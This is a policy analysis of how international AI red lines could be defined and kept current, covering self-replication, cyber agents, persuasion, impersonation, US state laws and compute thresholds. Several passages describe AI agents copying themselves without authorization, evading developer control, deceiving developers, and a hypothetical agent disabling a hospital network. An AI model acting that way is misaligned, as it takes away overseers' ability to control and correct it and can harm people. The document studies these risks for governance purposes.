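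OpenAI's definition of "autonomous replication and adaptation" is even more demanding. It requires a system to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. A system could make unauthorized copies of itself for years without meeting this definition. OpenAI lists the capability as a subject for research and has set no threshold for it, because it considers its account of the threat too immature.

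A ban on the act of unauthorized copying would be fairly easy to write, but banning the capability would require an agreed test, and the published definitions differ too much to provide one.

### Self-improvement without human authorization

One proposal discussed in London was an outright ban on systems that update their own weights in real time without human involvement. A system that retrains itself overnight, with nobody approving the change, would clearly violate the ban, while a research team that trains a new model and uses an older one to correct spelling in its code would not. The ban is harder to apply if an AI system designs the experiments and writes nearly all the code for its successor, while an engineer explicitly authorizes every step but contributes almost nothing else.

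According to The Future Society, participants noted that AI systems were already helping to train and improve other AI systems. Because this process is continuous, they said, any limit would look arbitrary and be politically and technically contentious.

Companies have tried to define limits by the speed of AI progress. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Its example is a step like the one from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Anthropic refers to a doubling of the rate of progress, which would cut the same step to 10 weeks. A laboratory that took seven weeks would have more than doubled its pace without reaching OpenAI's speed threshold, although this comparison is rough because the companies may not measure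 progress in the same way. Anthropic clarified its definition in April 2026 after readers pointed out that the wording was unclear.

The speed thresholds and the campaign's wording address different concerns. A laboratory that moves five times as fast, with a manager approving every step, would be at OpenAI's most serious level without having done anything unauthorized. Drafters would first have to decide whether the danger is the lack of authorization or the speed. They could then set a numerical threshold, but someone would still have to estimate how fast the laboratory would have moved without AI. This red line is much harder to define than the one on copying.

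### Offensive cyber agents

The proposed ban covers the "uncontrolled release" of cyberoffensive agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* adds minimum examples, including attacks on well-protected infrastructure carried out autonomously from start to finish, and the exploitation of newly found software flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

Publishing an agent that anyone can download and use to attack a power grid would violate this red line, but a security firm running one on a client's network with the client's permission would not. A general-purpose model that is very good at finding security flaws, sold with filters against misuse, falls between these cases. Defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers. Whether the release is "uncontrolled" presumably depends on how often users get round the filters, and the wording gives no acceptable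 rate.

OpenAI had to classify such a model in 2026. Based on test results and expert assessments, it first announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

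A developer can apply a cyber threshold to a real model, although words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgment. Testers can see whether an attack on a practice network succeeds, a more direct measurement than any available for biological weapons.

Under the campaign's wording, Astra would be legal as long as OpenAI controlled its release. IDAIS would ban any system able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses, which might well include Astra. Both texts are clear enough for a government to see this difference, which would matter a great deal to it if one of its companies had built the model. The cyberattack ban is probably the closest to usable of the capability bans, provided that drafters replace "uncontrolled" with a list of required controls.

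### Superhuman persuasion

One red line in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* applies only if a system has persuasive abilities that "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" and someone uses it to manipulate large populations simultaneously.

A covert operation that used such a system to send millions of voters personalised lies before an election would meet both conditions, while a chatbot that helped one smoker to quit, at the smoker's request, would not. A harder case is a health ministry that openly uses the same system to send millions of people accurate, personally tailored arguments for vaccination. The ministry would be shifting beliefs on a huge scale with a method that no human campaigner could match. Whether most people called this persuasion or manipulation would probably depend on how much they trusted the ministry, so the answer would vary between countries.

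*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) provides evidence that systems have already met the first condition, as it found that AI was more persuasive than human experts. The result holds for the tasks and experts tested, and an expert debater may be a poor salesman, so a treaty would have to specify which experts count. If the finding is enough to meet the condition, whether the ban applies now depends on how "manipulate" is defined. Some participants in London favoured a version without that word, which would bar from the market any system with "superhuman persuasion" abilities based on targeting or psychological profiling. That would be easier to test, but it might ban products already in use.

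The participants also disagreed about what should count as "material" manipulation and how to prove that an AI system caused a particular psychological harm. Effects differ from person to person and often appear late. The Future Society reports a proposal to compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone, but this comparison would measure capability, not harm. Several participants warned that governments might never act on psychological harms if they waited for the "quantifiable evidence" that industry wanted. If they are right, asking for a precise definition can be a way to delay a rule.

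Another suggestion was to look for hidden loyalty, where a provider secretly designs a system to serve its own interests instead of the user's. This replaces an argument about the system's effects with a question about its design, which could be answered from documents. However, it would not cover an openly partisan system.

OpenAI has no threshold for persuasion. In 2025 it moved the subject from its Preparedness Framework to its usage rules and misuse investigations. In its later framework for regulators, it calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. What can be measured under this red line is probably too broad to ban, and there is no accepted way to measure the narrower behavior that people want banned.

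### Undisclosed impersonation

The last proposal would ban AI systems that deceive users into believing they are interacting with a human. A telephone bot that answers "yes" when a caller asks whether it is a person would violate the rule, but a chatbot plainly labeled as AI at the top of the window would not. The OECD.AI post adds that a system may not pass itself off as a real person, imply that it has a body, or pretend to be in the same place as the user.

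The hard cases are mostly about consent and notice. A user may set up a game in which the AI plays a detective and never leaves the role. A company may disclose the bot on page 30 of its terms of service. Someone may send an AI-written letter under their own name. Drafters can deal with each case in a sentence, for example by allowing role-play that the user requested and requiring the notice to appear in the conversation. A tester can measure compliance by talking to the system, asking it what it is and reading the transcript.

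Impersonation meets the other criteria less well. A bot that hides its nature while booking a restaurant table is far less serious than one that helps make a pathogen, although the World Economic Forum group argues that impersonation undermines trust and can facilitate fraud. The group also wants red lines to demand more of developers than a simple output filter. Adding a label would be easy, but making sure that a system never claims to be human, even after hours of conversation with a user trying to trick it, is a serious engineering problem and harder than defining the red line.

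### Company thresholds as treaty language

The campaign's organisers point to company safety policies as evidence that developers have already started to put behaviour prohibitions into practice. OpenAI's thresholds, in shortened form, are these:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices to create known threats | Helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
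| Cyber | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI research | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation of progress in one-fifth of the 2024 time |

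These definitions are more precise than the campaign's examples. The biology and cyber definitions reappear almost word for word in the document OpenAI wrote for regulators, so such wording can move from company policy into a legal setting. But the two documents define severe harm differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The document for regulators includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Governments negotiating a treaty would have to choose between dollar thresholds that differ by a factor of at least 100, and they could not determine the right one with a laboratory test.

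The thresholds also trigger safeguards rather than an absolute ban. OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. When Astra reached that level in cyber, the company announced stronger safeguards for its release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly lists capability thresholds that would call for heightened mitigations.

OpenAI also decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and describes this decision as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post by an outside reader, points out that the framework gives no details of the capability tests. The company can also change the framework's wording. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was doing so in August 2026, after Astra had come close to the Critical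 cyber threshold.

Late in 2026 OpenAI proposed a numerical alternative. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company argued for shared capability thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th piece of a text before seeing it, then over *N* pieces

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*).

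A language model that gives each piece of a text a one-in-twenty chance has a perplexity of 20, and better models score lower. A treaty could set a specific perplexity limit instead of using words like "substantially".

However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains that models make by reasoning step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch. The values are hard to compare partly because they depend on the test text and on how each laboratory splits it into tokens. Perplexity also measures general ability, so it could support a limit on how capable models may become, but it doesn't distinguish a model that helps with weapons from one that refuses.

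### Do the lines have a trigger?

After the campaign's launch, a critic on LessWrong argued that almost none of its examples were red lines in the ordinary sense, because they had no clear threshold that would trigger drastic action if crossed. The critic invented three deliberately bad examples for comparison: bans on AI that threatens many people's jobs, AI that communicates inaccurate information, and AI that takes water from communities short of it. The critic could see no difference in form between these and the campaign's examples.

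As written, most of the examples fail this test because "facilitate", "significantly" and "uncontrolled" do not specify when a line has been crossed. But the critic also complained that AI systems already impersonate humans, which nobody could say with confidence unless that line was clear enough for people to recognise a violation.

Segerie conceded that the grey area around the behaviour prohibitions was "relatively problematic", but replied that governments should create a threshold where no natural one exists. He compared this to nuclear plants and aircraft, for which regulators choose a maximum yearly chance of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000, but could equally have chosen one ten times higher or lower. He also thought a technical body could work out and update the details, so the treaty would not need to contain them.

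A limit can be an arbitrary number and still work, as speed limits do because cars have speedometers. Segerie's answer is convincing for cyber agents, where testers can count successful attacks, and reasonable for biological weapons if someone pays for larger trials. It is much weaker for persuasion, because no instrument shows where persuasion becomes manipulation.

He also explained why the Global Call named no specific lines. Even the core team was "too unsure about the specific wording", he thought some versions would do more harm than good, and including any specific line would probably have killed the project. This is direct evidence that the lack of definitions kept precise bans out of the text that governments received. But better measurement would have solved only part of the problem, because a text that names a ban loses the supporters who disagree with that ban, however well it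 defines the terms.

### From most to least definable

Ranked by how much grey area would probably remain after a serious drafting effort, the six proposals come out as follows:

1. **Undisclosed impersonation.** The ban concerns an act that appears in a transcript, and a few exceptions cover most of the hard cases.
2. **Autonomous self-replication.** Copying is an identifiable event, provided that the treaty bans the act and states what counts as approval.
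3. **Offensive cyber agents.** Testers can observe whether attacks succeed, but drafters must specify the targets and the controls on release.
4. **Help with biological or chemical weapons.** The weapons are already illegal, but the amount of help depends on the user and is expensive to measure.
5. **Self-improvement without authorization.** Drafters could set a speed limit, but they would have to estimate progress without AI and decide whether a signature counts as control.
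6. **Superhuman persuasion.** Tests can compare AI with experts, but they cannot separate manipulation from legitimate influence.

The order of the middle four is debatable, and a ban on the capability to self-replicate would rank below the cyber line. Political interest does not follow this order. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* reports that the same six areas of risk came up at all its workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. That list includes mass manipulation, the hardest to define, and omits impersonation, the easiest. The participants were choosing what they found unacceptable and did not have to sign anything, so this shows only that they did not choose red lines for how clearly they could be defined.

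## What domestic AI laws show about definitions

Legislators in Europe, the United States and Asia have written binding AI rules, but they often left the most difficult terms undefined. Most of their outright bans apply to uses of AI, while the laws that address the most dangerous capabilities mainly require companies to assess and disclose risks.

### Prohibited uses in the EU and China

The best-known outright bans are in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* summarises them as bans on subliminal manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, indiscriminate biometric categorisation and some real-time biometric identification. All of them prohibit uses of AI.

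The ban on manipulation is the most instructive, because persuasion ranked as the hardest to define of the campaign's proposals. The Act covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A health ministry that openly sends people accurate arguments for vaccination would probably be safe, since it neither deceives nor harms them. The wording is less clear about when a persuasive shopping assistant "materially" distorts a customer's choice. The EU enacted the ban anyway and left such cases to regulators and courts.

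A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material that apply from 2 December 2026. These bans were easier to draft because criminal law in many countries already covered such material made without AI. The bans may still affect how developers build models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's training data and safety tuning determine whether it can produce sexual images of children.

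The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 51 applies to models with "high-impact capabilities" and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A provider can therefore tell whether the presumption applies before anyone has measured what the model can do, although training compute becomes a poorer guide to ability as methods improve. Under Article 52, the provider can still argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. A model above the threshold remains legal, but its provider must test it, assess its risks and report serious incidents.

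One Chinese rule comes closer to a behaviour prohibition. According to the same OECD.AI post, it requires providers of generative AI to demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. What counts as sensitive can change with politics, but this vagueness causes the government little trouble because it both enforces the rule and decides what it means. China's broader AI Safety Governance Framework recommends avoiding or strictly controlling high-risk applications, but it is not binding.

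### Catastrophic risk in three American states

Three American states have defined the dangers that worry the red-lines campaign most. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

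- gives "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This list overlaps with the campaign's proposals on weapons, cyber agents and loss of control. The statute has a long section of definitions, but it doesn't define "expert-level", "cyberattack" or "meaningful". These words are about as vague as "facilitate" and "uncontrolled" in the campaign's examples.

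New York's RAISE Act, as amended by New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines both terms in almost the same words. So does Illinois' SB 315, which became Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* in July 2026. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither had been tested in a real dispute by December 2026.

None of the three laws bans a model for being too dangerous. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the Californian approach as "structured transparency". A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The law defines catastrophic risk, but each company defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, and its framework must explain how it does so.

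An earlier version of California's bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Another committee analysis describes later amendments that folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". The legislature chose 50 deaths, and the law now applies that number. This supports Segerie's argument that governments can create a threshold where no natural one exists.

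The table compares the main European and American rules. The EU fines shown are the maximums under the AI Act. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two amounts.

| Law | Trigger | Harm threshold | Who settles doubtful cases | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: prohibited practices | A listed practice, such as social scoring; from 2 December 2026 also AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | No figure | National authorities, then courts | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
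| EU AI Act: systemic-risk models | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | No figure | European Commission, then EU courts | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties require revenue above $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The developer first; a court if the Attorney General sues | $1 million per violation |
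| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | The developer first, under any rules a state office writes; a court if the Attorney General sues | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | The developer first, with yearly outside audits from 2028; a court if the Attorney General sues | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

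### One incident under two statutes

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue runs an agent on a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The agent copies itself to a rented server without permission and disables a hospital's network before its operators can stop it. Two patients die, and the damage comes to $40 million. The company does business in California and New York, and both laws are in force. The company learns all this on 1 March.

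Both statutes cover the company and the model. The harm is far below the catastrophic threshold, but both laws also require the company to report critical safety incidents, which include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury." Neither law defines loss of control. The missing definition hardly matters in this case, because the operators tried to stop the agent and failed. If they had not been watching, the company's lawyers might argue that the company never lost control.

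California gives the company 15 days, so its report to the state's Office of Emergency Services is due by 16 March. New York gives it 72 hours from when it has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so its report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services is due by 4 March. If people are still in imminent danger, both states require the company to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours. A company that missed the deadline a second time would risk a penalty of up to $1 million in California and up to $3 million in New York.

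Neither statute punishes the company for what the agent did. If the company had followed its own safety framework, published accurate documents and reported on time, it would owe nothing under either statute, although the families could still sue under other laws.

If the hospital's backup system works and nobody is hurt, the loss-of-control clause no longer applies, because it requires death or injury. The agent has still replicated without authorization, which the campaign wants to ban outright. The company would have to report the event only if it fell under another clause, such as the one on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The California committee's analysis shows that the harm requirement was deliberate, since the amendments limited some types of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Agents do sometimes act without permission. Schwab and colleagues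 note that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems or people across ten evaluation runs.

### Borrowed wording

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition mostly because legislators copied it, not because they reached it independently. New York's original act combined the threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. Lawmakers then replaced much of the act with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Illinois modelled its act substantially on the other two, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The compute threshold is older than all three laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that it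 mirrors the one in Executive Order 14110, an earlier federal order on AI.

Copying is still relevant to a treaty, which also requires governments to accept words that someone else wrote. New York gave up parts of its own definition, and it cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The states still differ in what they require of companies. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline, and Illinois became the first state to require independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports. These three states therefore found it easier to agree on definitions than on duties. But the states share a legal system, regulate the same few companies and don't fear each other as military rivals.

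Schwab and colleagues report that South Korea's compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. In Korea a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test, whereas in the EU reaching the compute threshold is enough for a model to be presumed to carry systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore falls under the EU presumption but outside the Korean category. Negotiators could compromise on a number between the two, but they would still have to agree on whether compute alone is enough.

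### Rules in twenty middle powers

Schwab and colleagues looked for patterns across many more legal systems. Their August 2026 working paper covers twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, including the EU, Brazil, Japan and Kenya, and leaves out the United States and China.

Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They looked for rules on assessing systemic risk, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They divided each document into provisions and recorded who had to do what, and with what legal force. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a result. An AI model helped extract much of the material, a researcher checked each provision against the original, and outside experts reviewed the findings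 for each jurisdiction.

The study found 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 concerned a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions were binding, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions, which amounts to roughly five rules across all twenty jurisdictions. No prohibition specified a level of capability at which it would take effect. Only one dealt with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none with offensive cyber capability.

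The researchers conclude that national practice "largely cannot" supply the raw material for a binding agreement on red lines. The international debate focuses on what AI systems can do, while most domestic bans concern what people do with them. One of the paper's authors works at The Future Society, which helps run the red-lines campaign, but the conclusion is unlikely to reflect the campaign's interests because The Future Society would presumably have preferred the opposite result.

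The study's percentages do not describe the world as a whole, because the researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately. They also excluded defence and national security, which would include some rules on weapons. Some of the mismatch depends on how one sorts the bans. Eight of the EU's Article 5 prohibitions on surveillance fit none of the campaign's six areas of risk, although the campaign gives mass surveillance as an example of a red line.

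Even so, the results suggest that unclear terms do not prevent binding rules. Of the 20 binding documents, 15 impose duties without defining general-purpose AI or any similar class of system, while nearly half of the non-binding documents do define it. If governments needed a definition before they could make binding law, definitions should be more common in the binding documents. This evidence is not conclusive, because some laws do not need such a definition. A law against fake campaign videos, for example, has to define the videos but not the kind of model that made them.

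The prohibitions are concentrated in manipulation, children's safety and human rights, even though cyberattacks and help with weapons are easier to define than manipulation. Ease of definition therefore does not explain the choice of subjects either. Schwab and colleagues attribute the pattern to legal history. Where criminal law or online-safety rules already forbid the conduct, legislators can cover the AI version with an amendment. The explanation is plausible. If existing law already covers people who make bioweapons, there is less need for an AI-specific ban on helping them.

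Existing rules on loss of control address a shared concern, but they have no common threshold or trigger that treaty drafters could adopt. Ethics principles in the United Arab Emirates rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives humans. The Australian state of New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a real-time kill switch. India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions, and the EU's code of practice commits developers not to proceed under certain conditions.

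### From domestic law to a treaty

These laws make it hard to argue that AI is too poorly understood for binding rules. But the same wording might not work in a treaty, because domestic law has ways of dealing with vague terms that treaties often lack.

In California, a dispute over "meaningful human oversight" can go to a judge, and the company must accept the ruling. New York's new office can write more detailed rules before any dispute arises. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if they have consented to its jurisdiction. Without an agreed interpreter, each government would interpret a treaty on AI red lines for itself.

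Misreading a legal term also has much smaller consequences for a company than for a government. For the company in the hospital example, California's maximum penalty for one violation is 0.05% of annual revenue. A government that accepted a ban on a capability might have to give up something it considered vital to its defence, so it would want to know what the words meant before it signed.

The domestic laws also leave out the activities that would cause the most trouble in a treaty. The definition of catastrophic risk in the three American states excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the EU and South Korea exempt systems used solely for defence or national security. Governments would find a treaty with the same exceptions easier to accept, but it would leave rivals free to build the systems they most fear each other having.

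A treaty could get around part of this problem by requiring each party to ban certain conduct by its own companies and letting national courts settle doubtful cases. Countries would then apply the same words differently, and a government could protect a favoured company by enforcing the ban weakly. These flaws would matter less for a ban on undisclosed impersonation than for one on military cyber agents, because governments have less to lose if a foreign court is lenient about impersonation.

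The EU provides the strongest evidence that loose terms can bind sovereign states. All 27 members are subject to the AI Act's prohibitions, including the one on manipulation, although nobody has settled exactly what "materially" distorting behaviour means. They could accept this because they already had common institutions and a court whose rulings bind them. The United States, China and Russia share no such court, and more precise wording would only partly make up for that.

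For use prohibitions, negotiators already have binding texts to start from, and undefined terms look manageable. There is less evidence on capability bans because legislators have mostly avoided them. California's drafters may have removed the separate definition of dangerous capabilities because they couldn't write a good one, or because they wanted to require less of companies. The second explanation is at least as likely as the first, since the same round of amendments also simplified disclosure and gave smaller developers lighter duties.

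## Keeping definitions current as the technology changes

Even a good definition of a red line might be useless by the time a treaty took effect, because AI changes within months. A legislature can change a number in a statute within a year or two, as New York did, but amending a treaty with dozens of parties usually takes longer.

Definitions go out of date in three ways. A number that stands in for danger, such as a limit on training compute, can stay the same while dangerous models begin to fall below it. A test can become so easy that nearly every new model gets top marks. Developers can also find a technique that the wording doesn't cover. These problems affect bans on capabilities most, because they depend on a test or a number, and bans on acts least. A rule that chatbots must not pose as humans, for example, will mean much the same in ten years.

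### Why a compute threshold drifts

The compute thresholds in European and American law assume that the most dangerous models need the largest training runs. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If they cut the requirement by a factor *r* every year, a model that takes *C₀* operations to train today will need

*C*(*t*) = *C₀* / *rᵗ*

after *t* years.

The usual value of *r* is 3, from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study found the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 each year (interval 1.8 to 6.3).

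Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reached a central estimate of a 6-fold gain from better methods and data. They placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe, to see how much extra compute alone improved a model. They credited the rest of the progress among leading models to better methods and data. The three families gave very different answers, so the estimates range from 1, meaning no gain, to 50.

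The table applies these rates to a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today.

| Gain per year | Basis | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 2024 study, low end | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 47 months |
| 3 times | 2024 study, rounded | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
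| 50 times | Ho and colleagues, high end | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

If the compute needed to train the model fell by a factor of 3 each year, within two years it would be far below the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ and barely above the EU's 10²⁵. At a factor of 6, it would be below both. Other summaries are no more precise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, while *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. Drafters therefore can't tell whether a threshold would need revision every few years or every few months.

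The falling number of chips needed for training also affects inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a training run that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 and would need only about 1,000 two years later. Inspectors who had been watching only the largest data centres would have to watch many smaller ones too. Barnett expects limits on compute to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card can ever train a dangerous model.

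A treaty might slow this drift by capping compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the training run. The standard estimate is a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, but for runs of about 10¹⁶ operations the gain may have been only 20-fold, or 35% a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise argues that better methods have mostly helped large runs, so progress might eventually stall if compute stopped growing. But 10¹⁶ operations is ten billion times less than 10²⁶, so the small-scale figure is weak evidence of what would happen under a realistic treaty limit. The same paper suggests that developers under a long-term cap might learn to make better use of small runs.

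Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress, according to the 2024 study cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A treaty could lower its threshold by a fixed factor every year to match average progress, but that would not protect it against another jump like the transformer.

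### When a test no longer separates models

Drafters could set a limit on test scores instead of compute. Ho and colleagues model the score of a model with ability *C* on a test of difficulty *D* as

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and α sets how steep it is. A model whose ability matches the difficulty scores 50%. If α(*C* − *D*) then rises from 0 to 1, the score climbs to 73%. The same improvement from 4 to 5 moves the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, and a few faulty questions could hide that difference.

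Most benchmarks become too easy to distinguish between the strongest models within years or even months, according to Ho and colleagues. They expect that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, although o3 ranks higher on their scale. A test that is too hard has the same problem, since two weak models of different ability would both score zero. Some tests also have high error rates, which limit the score that even a perfect model could reach. A treaty that relied on a test would therefore need procedures for correcting and replacing it.

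A test of dangerous abilities could saturate, as WinoGrande, which tests commonsense reasoning, did. If the treaty banned every model that scored above a pass mark, nearly all new models would then be illegal, though many might be harmless. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes can't necessarily help a beginner make a weapon. Once a test saturated, the parties would have to ban almost all new models or agree on a harder test.

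The common scale that Ho and colleagues built is a partial remedy because a limit on that scale could stay in place while evaluators replaced the underlying tests. But the scale reduces ability to one number and relies heavily on tests of mathematics and reasoning, so a government could learn very little about bioweapons risk from a limit of 3.0.

### When a technique falls outside the wording

Some recent models improve their answers by computing for longer after a user asks a question. A limit on training compute doesn't count this extra computation, and Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether it should. Barnett thinks governments may have to monitor the everyday running of models if the extra computation makes them dangerous, although monitoring would be easier if running them this way still required a large data centre. He has a similar worry about distributed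 training, in which a developer combines many clusters, each too small to need monitoring.

One way to keep a treaty's definitions current is to make them broad. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, wrote a full draft treaty that defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters. Its definition of AI covers tasks that require "cognition, planning, learning", because they fear that a treaty limited to machine learning would encourage researchers to seek the same abilities by other methods. They admit that this definition may be too broad, since it could include spellcheckers.

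Even this draft's definition of the methods used to build frontier models leaves out prompting, which changes a model's instructions but not its parameters. A new prompt could make an old, legal model much more capable without any regulated training. The commentary on the draft acknowledges this gap and says repeated testing is meant to catch such gains.

A ban based on purpose, like the one in the Biological Weapons Convention, would cover new techniques without amendment, but it would work less well for general-purpose AI models because the same model can serve many purposes.

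### How other treaties change their terms

Treaties on weapons, pollution and shipping have faced similar problems for decades. They differ in who can block a change and how long a change takes.

| Method | Who can block a change | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified change to a list: Chemical Weapons Convention | One objection sends it to all the parties, where more than a third of those voting can defeat it | Novichok nerve agents: 20 months from proposal to legal force |
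| Adjustment that binds every party: Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | More than a third of those voting, or half of either the developed or the developing countries voting | Faster phase-out of HCFC refrigerants, 2007–08: about 14 months |
| Technical annex: MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships | A third of the parties, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage; a single state can only exempt itself | Earlier retirement of single-hull oil tankers, 2003–05: 16 months from adoption to legal force |
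| Scientific panel: UN panel on AI | No state can veto its findings, but they bind nobody | 11 months from the promise of a panel in September 2024 to the resolution creating it |
| Periodic review: nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Any party, because reviews work by consensus | Meets every five years; Russia blocked the final text in 2022 |

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Any party can block an amendment to the convention by voting against it, but Article XV sets an easier procedure for technical changes to the schedules. The head of the convention's inspectorate has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, a council of 41 states has 90 days to make a recommendation, and the parties then have 90 days to object. If the council recommends the change and no party objects, it takes effect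 180 days after notice of its approval. The process takes about 14 months if each step takes the full time allowed.

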